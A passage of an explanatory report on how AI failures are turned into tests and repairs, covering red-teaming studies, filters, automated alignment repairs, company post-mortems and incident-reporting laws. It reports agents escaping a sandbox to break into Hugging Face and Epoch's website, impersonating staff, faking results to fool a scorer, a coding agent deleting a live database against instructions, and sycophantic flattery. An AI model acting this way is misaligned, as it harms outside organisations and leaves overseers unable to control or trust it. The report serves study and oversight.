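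A specific description can help more than a general warning. Suppose software judges whether each of 100 posts is a threat. It gets 76 of the 80 posts in standard language right, but only 4 of the 20 in dialect. Without the software, a reader who knows the dialect would judge 70% of each kind correctly.

| What the reader does | Correct judgements out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows the software every time | 80 |
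| Takes over the posts in dialect | 90 |
| Ignores the software every time | 70 |

A reader who knows the software is weak on dialect can take over those 20 posts and raise the total from 80 to 90. Knowing only that it "may make mistakes" gives the reader no good way to decide which posts to check, and a reader who stops trusting it altogether does worse than before.

The description has to refer to something the user can see. In the translation case, a note that the software misread colloquial Arabic greetings would have been accurate but almost useless, because officers who knew no Arabic could not tell that the post was a greeting. They could have used an on-screen warning that the post was in colloquial Arabic and that such posts were often mistranslated. Even then, they would have needed a rule for sending flagged posts to an Arabic speaker.

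Incident records alone cannot provide these descriptions because they do not show how often a failure occurs. A developer would have to collect many posts of the same kind, check the translations and calculate the error rate.

Language models make this harder. People ask them for such varied things that nobody can list all the groups of cases in advance, and many answers have no agreed standard of accuracy. Developers also update the models, which can make an accurate warning misleading. If an update allowed the software in the example to judge 18 of the 20 dialect posts correctly, a reader who always followed it would make 94 correct judgements. A reader who still relied on the old description and judged those posts personally would make 90. Whoever publishes such a description therefore has to repeat the tests after each update.

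## Experiments that turn known failures into tests and fixes

Developers can try to remove a known weakness, rather than only warn about it, and keep a test that will fail if the weakness returns. OpenAI added tests of this kind after a 2025 update made ChatGPT too eager to agree with its users.

### From a failure to a test

For the "good morning" mistranslation, the procedure might go like this:

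1. Engineers collect failing cases, say 20 harmless Arabic posts that the software translated as threats.
2. They describe what the cases have in common. Perhaps all are colloquial greetings whose verbs resemble verbs of violence.
3. They write a test that runs each post through the software and checks the result for a threat.
4. They change the model, or the way the product presents translations.
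5. They retest on the 20 old posts, on new greetings of the same kind, and on ordinary posts, including some real threats.

The table gives invented results for three possible repairs.

| Repair | Old greetings translated harmlessly (of 20) | New greetings translated harmlessly (of 100) | Real threats translated as threats (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 95 |
| Store correct translations of the 20 posts | 20 | 60 | 95 |
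| Delete violent words from every translation | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Train on more colloquial Arabic | 18 | 92 | 94 |

The best repair ranks last when tested only on the old posts. Storing 20 translations doesn't help the next person who writes a greeting, and deleting violent words makes the software useless to anyone who needs to know about a threat.

Old cases can also mislead when a system's output varies from run to run. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts. Engineers run them all once and keep the 100 or so that fail. If they run those again without changing anything, about 90 will pass. They need to rerun the unrepaired version alongside the repaired one, or they will attribute these chance passes to the repair.

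### Rounds of trying to fool a model

Researchers have been repeating this cycle with language software since at least 2019. For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), people wrote messages designed to get past a detector of offensive language. There were three rounds of 1,000 messages, and after each round the researchers retrained the detector on everything collected so far. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a public platform for collecting examples meant to fool the best current models over several rounds. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) automated the work, using one model to write test prompts and a classifier to pick out the bad replies.

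It was unclear whether the retrained models had learned anything general. Kaushik and colleagues found in 2021 that training on a single round of such data improved accuracy only on other examples written to fool a model. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tried 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their models had to read a paragraph and decide whether a statement followed from it. Three separate groups of paid workers wrote the statements. The first group had no model to fool, the second tried to fool the same model throughout, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

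The final test used about 1,000 statements that experts had written without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements from the last group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Training on collected failures can therefore improve a model beyond those specific failures, but a company that retrains after two or three well-known incidents may see little of this wider benefit. All the statements concerned the same 10 paragraphs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would perform on unfamiliar paragraphs.

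### Filters tested on real failures

Those failures came from people trying to cause them. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether existing filters would have caught failures that had happened in public. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources and kept 68, including one in which Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. Each had to be a text conversation that had harmed, or could have harmed, the organisation running the language model, with credible evidence of most of what the user and the software had written.

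For each conversation, the researchers wrote a safe version with the bad replies corrected. They ran both versions through 10 filters and three general-purpose language models instructed to act as filters. The 10 filters caught between 7 and 52 of the 68 failures, and six caught fewer than half. The table shows four of the filters and all three language models.

| System | Failures caught (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
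|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

LLM Guard caught more than any of the other nine filters, but it also flagged about half of the safe conversations. A customer service chatbot that stopped that often would be nearly useless. The paper gives the false positive rate as 40% because it divides false alarms by all alarms instead of by all safe conversations.

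Le Jeune and colleagues give three reasons for the misses. Many filters cannot follow a conversation over several messages. They have no source of facts to check a false claim against, and misinformation made up more than a third of the incidents. They also don't have access to a particular company's rules, such as which discounts a chatbot may offer.

The language models did better, but the comparison has limitations. The researchers gave the models a list of 10 types of hazard drawn from the same incidents, and the more famous cases may have been in their training data. For filters that could not handle whole conversations, flagging the user's message counted as a success, even if the filter would have passed the chatbot's reply. Le Jeune and colleagues say that 68 examples are too few for a quantitative benchmark. The filters also date from 2025 or earlier.

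A filter that catches a bad reply completes the first step, detecting a failure. The incident review also gives a rough idea of how often companies reach the third step. In 69% of the incidents, the application kept operating as before. Companies patched the application in 19% and shut it down in 12%. Some companies may have made repairs without announcing them.

### Rebuilding accidents to test their causes

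An agent's mistakes depend on the files, tools and permissions around it, so they cannot be tested on a transcript alone, as a filter can. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline simulations. In one incident, from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. The report attributed the deletion to the use of one database for both the agent's development work and the live site.

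The researchers built an imitation of the project in which the software's tests share a database with the live data, so running the tests wipes that data. They also built a control that differs only in using a temporary database for the tests. Agents running on current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all the simulations, five models from four companies repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

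This comparison tests a cause, which is the second step. It shows that a shared database is enough to make current agents destroy data. It cannot prove what happened at Replit, because the researchers did not have the company's logs and filled gaps in the reports with neutral assumptions.

Wang and colleagues also tested a fix, adding a warning after each result from a software tool that named the danger and its consequence, such as the loss of the live database. Harm fell for all five models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell to 2%. A note of the same length that did not mention the danger left harm at 83% to 98%, so the reduction came from the warning's content. The fix could protect another company with a shared database, but it would not help an agent recognise a danger that nobody had listed.

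### Automated repairs for ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to find repairs. The study covered 10 kinds of failure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user who is wrong
- jailbreaks, in which a trick gets the model to help with a harmful request
- prompt injection
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
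- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

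A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. If a model behaves well in 40% of cases and training raises this to 70%, the method has closed half of the 60-point gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, not the ordinary average of 50%. A method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero overall.

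Anthropic, which supported the work through its fellowship programme, reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all 10 failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly worked in Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several messages.

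To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if a score fell by more than chance could explain, which meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points with 200 to 300 questions per test. Scores for following instructions fell for all 10 reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix says that the check "rules out a collapse" and does not certify that capability is unchanged.

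In separate week-long runs on larger models, they also rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests. On one of these models, the top method scored 48 but failed this check, and the best method that passed all the checks scored 22. Without the check, the agents' top method would have been one that made the model less useful, much like the invented repair that deleted violent words.

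The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result for each failure was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates it. The researchers covered only seven of the 10 failures, and may not have been the strongest people in the field. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

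The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

### Training to the known cases

Once developers know what a test contains, they can train for that test and little else. Chen and colleagues showed this by giving one team of agents a single prompt injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second prompt injection benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third. They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but on average the winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

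Tests on unseen cases exposed these false repairs, so the objection does not defeat the approach. But unseen cases can still be too similar to the old ones. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, invents variations, and sets aside the most unusual kinds for a final test. After a repair for sycophancy, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B failed on about 5% of those unseen prompts. On a sycophancy benchmark by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The repair caused almost no loss on general tests. The two sycophancy tests use different measures, so the gap between 5% and 42% is only weak evidence that the agent's own prompts were easier. The repair did much less for another model, Llama 3.1, because the agent had to use 85% of the training data to preserve that model's general abilities.

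More training on known failures may not help either. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), training on errors found by an automated search improved results on similar errors, but the gains faded beyond 150 to 200 examples. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they ran Petri on methods that ranked differently on a benchmark. On a deception scale where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 5.7. The top method's higher benchmark score brought no visible benefit in the simulated conversations, though the researchers say they tested too few methods to know why.

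Unseen tests can also miss the same kinds of failure as the tests that developers trained on. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares 487 records of agent incidents and weaknesses with InjecAgent, the prompt-injection benchmark that Chen and colleagues held back for testing. All 1,054 InjecAgent test cases involve an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, including the Replit database deletion, so a model could pass every InjecAgent case and still fail in these ways.

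Newly collected failures are a better safeguard, because nobody could have trained on them. Developers could set aside every incident reported after they finished a repair, rebuild the relevant ones as tests, and run the old and new versions of the model on them. The results would also show whether the developers had described the original pattern well enough to cover new cases. The simulations by Wang, Alam and colleagues make this affordable, because running the full set on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47.

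*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a deeper worry that automated safety research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues answer that they judge their repairs by benchmarks chosen in advance, not by anyone's opinion. This removes one source of error but leaves any mistakes in the benchmarks. It also gives agents a reason to cheat. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

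### Fewer failed tests and less harm

The repairs by Chen, Zhang and Wang and their colleagues reach the third step, since each changes a model or the information it receives. Evidence on the fourth step is indirect, because none of these experiments studied a repaired system in use. A lower failure rate in a simulation should mean less harm if people keep using the system as before. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their repairs survive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

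People may also respond to a repair by checking less. Suppose translation software turns 40 of every million Arabic greetings into threats, and police officers have an Arabic speaker check 90% of the posts it translates as threats. Four mistranslations per million go unchecked. A repair cuts the mistranslations to 10 per million, and every test confirms it. But the officers come to trust the software and have only half of these posts checked, so five mistranslations per million now go unchecked.

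## Investigations published by AI laboratories

Those experiments ended before anyone used a repaired system. AI companies' post-mortems cover failures that reached users or other organisations' computers. They usually explain causes better than news stories do because the company has the logs. But companies choose which failures to write about, and they tend to repair the whole service at once, which leaves no unrepaired version for comparison.

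### A flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff could see a problem. They changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

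OpenAI conducted its own investigation of the failure and named no outside reviewer. Willison (2025), a software blogger, had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

The longer account traces the change to training. GPT-4o writes answers, several "reward signals" rate them, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report testing this explanation by retraining the model without the new signal.

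Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user trial, and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. A model that has learned to win users' approval will probably do well in a trial that measures approval. The testers were judging something else, so their doubts should have carried more weight.

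OpenAI promised to let problems of this kind block a release even when its metrics look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. When it published the account, it had restored the old model but was still working on the new release checks.

OpenAI's account doesn't say how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update, so nobody can calculate a recurrence rate from it. Later models also differ from GPT-4o in many other ways. A good score on a new sycophancy test would not rule out a recurrence either, since the model that Zhang and colleagues repaired did far better on one such test than on another. OpenAI could at least run its new release checks on the version it withdrew. The checks would need more work if that version passed. If it failed, they would probably have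 stopped the April release, though they might still miss a future unwelcome change in behaviour.

### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. The company opened an investigation late that month and found three separate faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces them to the computing systems that run Claude, not to the model itself.

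| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | New routing from 4 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | Change reversed on 2 September |
| A bug in the software that prepares programs for the chips | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest next token sometimes went missing | Change reversed on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

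The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

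Benchmarks are poor at detecting this kind of fault, even when it is obvious to a user who gets several bad answers in a row. Suppose Claude normally answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. If eight questions go to the wrong servers and Claude gets them all wrong, its score falls by at most eight, but chance alone could easily move it by 13. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which further reduces the effect on the score.

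Anthropic was also not running its quality tests continuously on the live service. A test on a correctly configured server could not have revealed that other requests were being sent to the wrong servers. The complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with the change in traffic.

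Even Anthropic's own engineers lacked some of the evidence for their investigation, because the company's privacy rules limit their access to conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. Ezell and colleagues found the same conflict between privacy and investigation in the companies' rules on keeping logs.

The third fault dates back to December 2024, when engineers added a workaround after discovering that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next token. In August 2025 they repaired what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, so the software began dropping the most likely token again. The same symptom had returned with a different cause, as in one of Waymo's later school bus cases.

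Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. It also reversed the August change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there. This was sensible, but it means nobody knows whether the fault contributed to the complaints about Sonnet 4.

Anthropic reported that it had added a test for unexpected characters and developed more sensitive quality tests. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. The dated updates on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), support the broad timeline, but Anthropic wrote those too. Users could see whether the stray characters had gone, but not whether Anthropic was running the promised tests.

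Anthropic is better placed than OpenAI to measure recurrence, at least for the routing fault. It has already calculated the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, which accounts for exposure. If it published that share every month, outsiders could track it even as the models changed.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a program with a known weakness and has to develop a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, but agents got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained passwords and limited internal data and downloaded four private collections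 of code.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. The staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those passwords because of the attack, and the two companies' records of the incident matched.

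### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had missed or misjudged several warnings. Its report gives this sequence:

- May: agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared software service. On 26 May some of them used the service to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found agents using a message board, but the responders on duty advised that the test could continue.
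- 4 and 5 July: heavy activity by the agents made the service crash. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.
- 5 and 6 July: engineers rebuilt the service, closed the known weaknesses and reported one to the software's developer.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- 8 July: agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI noticed the failure, found a technical cause and changed the system, but the agents still got out about a day after testing resumed. The repair closed particular routes, but the agents still had tasks they could not solve and a shared service they could use to look for help. According to OpenAI, the managers responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not see its importance. The staff who responded on 27 June apparently could have had the test stopped but judged it unnecessary, whereas in the Washington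 collision the people who saw the danger could not move the helicopter route.

### Who investigated, and with what access

OpenAI led its own investigation, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The three wrote a joint report, so METR and Redwood provide a single outside account. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI services for the analysis.

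The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and wrote. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With this wider set, they could tell how many of the board's users had joined the attack, which they could not have learned from suspicious transcripts alone.

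OpenAI also limited the investigation. It set the dates, could remove non-public information from the report, and suggested changes to the draft. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their wording. The NTSB, by contrast, excludes airlines from the analysis.

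The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule this out.

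### Where the accounts differ

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Mainly April to July 2026 | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
| Tasks without a solution | No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks | ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% may be impossible |
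| Tampering with records | No effect on the logs that graders and monitors see, in the attempts it observed | About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results |
| How the behaviour developed in training | Cheating and probing increased in the training runs behind the main model | Outside the agreed scope |

Accounts of the agents' motive differ, and the difference affects how to fix the problem. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents wanted answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to generate correct answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer and reject it if they had cheated, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers more securely would have done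 little good, because the agents already had them.

Both accounts suggest that impossible tasks contributed. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they could work for longer. Removing impossible tasks, or letting an agent report that it is stuck without losing credit, might therefore reduce this behaviour whatever the agents were looking for.

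OpenAI attributes the behaviour to rewards during training. One agent that had to recreate a program it could not see found a way to copy the hidden original instead, and training rewarded it for the result. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks this carried over to the improvised message board. These explanations are plausible and useful for preventing a repeat, but the outside investigators did not examine them. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether the developer's fixes would work.

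OpenAI's account of tampering is hard to reconcile with that of Wijk and colleagues, who found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had replaced the real result of an action with a false one. All were small, obvious tests aimed at fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI may have been describing different logs or different attempts. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI plans to rely more on monitoring what agents write and do, and this monitoring would be less reliable if agents could alter the records.

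### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym after the alert on 19 July and blocked new runs the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. Its report sets out changes to isolation, monitoring, training and incident response. The change most relevant to the decision of 27 June is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

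How much of the plan OpenAI had completed is hard to tell, because the report lists under "Changes made" some tools that the company "is developing", such as one for stopping tests across the whole organisation. Wijk and colleagues did not review the repairs. METR later tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents, and thezvi, in *AI #192*, summed up the exercise as "More work left to do".

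OpenAI tested some of its safeguards against the failure. In preliminary experiments, agents that ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product attacked systems outside the task at under 1% of the rate in the ordinary test set-up. This is the closest any of these post-mortems comes to a controlled comparison. But OpenAI's products already had those safeguards before the attack, so the result shows the effect of existing safeguards and gives little evidence of what the investigation added.

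OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is unsurprising, because the company improved its searches for this behaviour after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert might not have prevented the break-in, since staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

### Similar failures elsewhere

Between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar failure in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper's count of 19 instances across 122 attempts at two tasks. The attacks failed, and the institute knows of no harm. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters.

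This does not show that OpenAI's repairs had failed, because the institute ran its own tests in its own environment. It also had only a few days to react to the news, and OpenAI's full report was still a month away. ComplexDiscovery warns against treating the summer's incidents at four AI companies as one repeated failure. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown weakness to reach the internet, whereas configuration mistakes gave models from Anthropic and Meta access they should not have had. A company that fixed only the weakness in OpenAI's software would still have been exposed to configuration mistakes.

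OpenAI's record after the summer is also unclear. On 1 October, 444.hu's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026) reported that AI agents had tried and failed to break into a Canadian and a US government website. Transluce, the research company that found the attempts, recognised methods it had previously linked to OpenAI but could not confidently link these attempts to the company. OpenAI said it was investigating reports that its models had tried to reach public information on Canadian government sites. Even if the agents were OpenAI's, investigators could not call this a recurrence without knowing when the agents acted and which safeguards were in place.

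### Two accounts of an attack on Epoch's website

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs tested how AI agents behave when a task is impossible. It asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents' instructions repeatedly told them never to give up. Nobody directly told them to break into a website or pose as Epoch's staff, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

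On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrator passwords and restricted test records. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and set up a "hotline" for agents to write to them. Within three hours the agents had sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to Epoch's decoy. In some messages they claimed to be Epoch employees, engineers or auditors.

Epoch agreed that the test could continue on a copy of its website. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that agents recognised the copy, returned to the real site and got round further blocks. Each block closed one route but left the agents with the same impossible task, as with OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July. Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

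Trajectory and Epoch each published an account of the attack. Trajectory knew what it had asked the agents to do. Epoch could see what reached its website, and its staff could question the agents during the attack. As the target, Epoch also had less reason than Trajectory to play the attack down. However, Epoch could not verify which model was involved, so the identification of Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes from Trajectory alone. Press reports also differ on the number of agents. Punto Informatico gives 80, which may cover the whole test and not just the first day.

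Neither organisation had trained the model, so neither could trace the behaviour to its training as OpenAI had done. The task and the instruction never to give up both probably contributed. Trajectory could separate their effects by giving the same task to agents that were free to stop. Google knows about the findings, but Punto Informatico found no information on whether the company had improved the model's safeguards.

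The case looks like a recurrence of the July incident. Both groups of agents had impossible tasks, set up a message board, and targeted another organisation's systems. But this time the model came from a different company, and Trajectory had chosen an impossible task on purpose. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's repairs worked, though it suggests that the failure is not limited to OpenAI's models. It also shows that a safety researcher could still run such a test against a live website two months after OpenAI had published its lessons about isolation.

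### What companies leave out

One company's disclosure can prompt another to look for the same failure. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). It might otherwise have missed these failures. Because Anthropic also reported how many runs it had searched, readers could calculate a rate of about one run in 23,500.

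Irregular, a company that built some of the test environments, published a post-mortem that explained the causes and repairs but did not give the total number of attacks, so readers could not judge the size of the problem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several break-ins sound like one.

Outsiders sometimes find incidents that a company has not described. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on a little-used public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. Their best guess is that OpenAI's staff discovered the posts and stopped them. The researchers could describe the agents' behaviour much better than its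 causes, because they could read the posts but not the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI has.

Companies could learn more about their repairs by introducing them in stages, as Waymo did with its school bus fix. Anthropic, for example, could assign a new safeguard at random to half of its test runs. At the rate it found, 70,000 runs without the safeguard would produce only about three break-ins, so Anthropic would do better to count every attempt to reach a system outside the task. It would have to count attempts the same way in both groups, because a safeguard that also improves monitoring would reveal more of them even if the agents behaved no differently.

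## Which failures get reported, and to whom

AI companies published most of those post-mortems voluntarily. The European Union and California already require companies to report some AI failures to the authorities, and New York will do so from January 2027, but the thresholds are high. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold.

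### What the laws cover

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | The regulator in the country where it happened | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
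| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Similar kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Under a code of practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm | The EU's AI Office | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
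| New York, RAISE Act | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours | A new state office, DIGIT | From January 2027 |

Near misses do not count as serious incidents in the EU, but California's law covers one kind of event in which nobody is hurt. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

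Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so probably only the rule on deception could have applied. Some of the agents faked results to fool an automatic scorer, but it would be hard to show that this made a catastrophe more likely. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, but the EU's code of practice also leaves gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the thousands of posts by OpenAI's agents on a public wiki were not clearly a security breach or a serious harm.

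The AI Act also exempts most testing done before a product goes on the market, but many of the failures AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened in tests. GovAI recommends that the EU and US states extend their reporting rules to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it will probably be delayed too. The rules for general-purpose models remain in place, but the delay affects systems that make decisions about people's jobs, benefits and dealings with the police. An algorithm like the one that ranked homeless applicants for housing would probably count as high-risk in the EU. California and New York would not require a report about that algorithm, however many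 people it harmed, or about the "good morning" arrest, because their laws apply only to the developers of very large models.

### Promises to disclose

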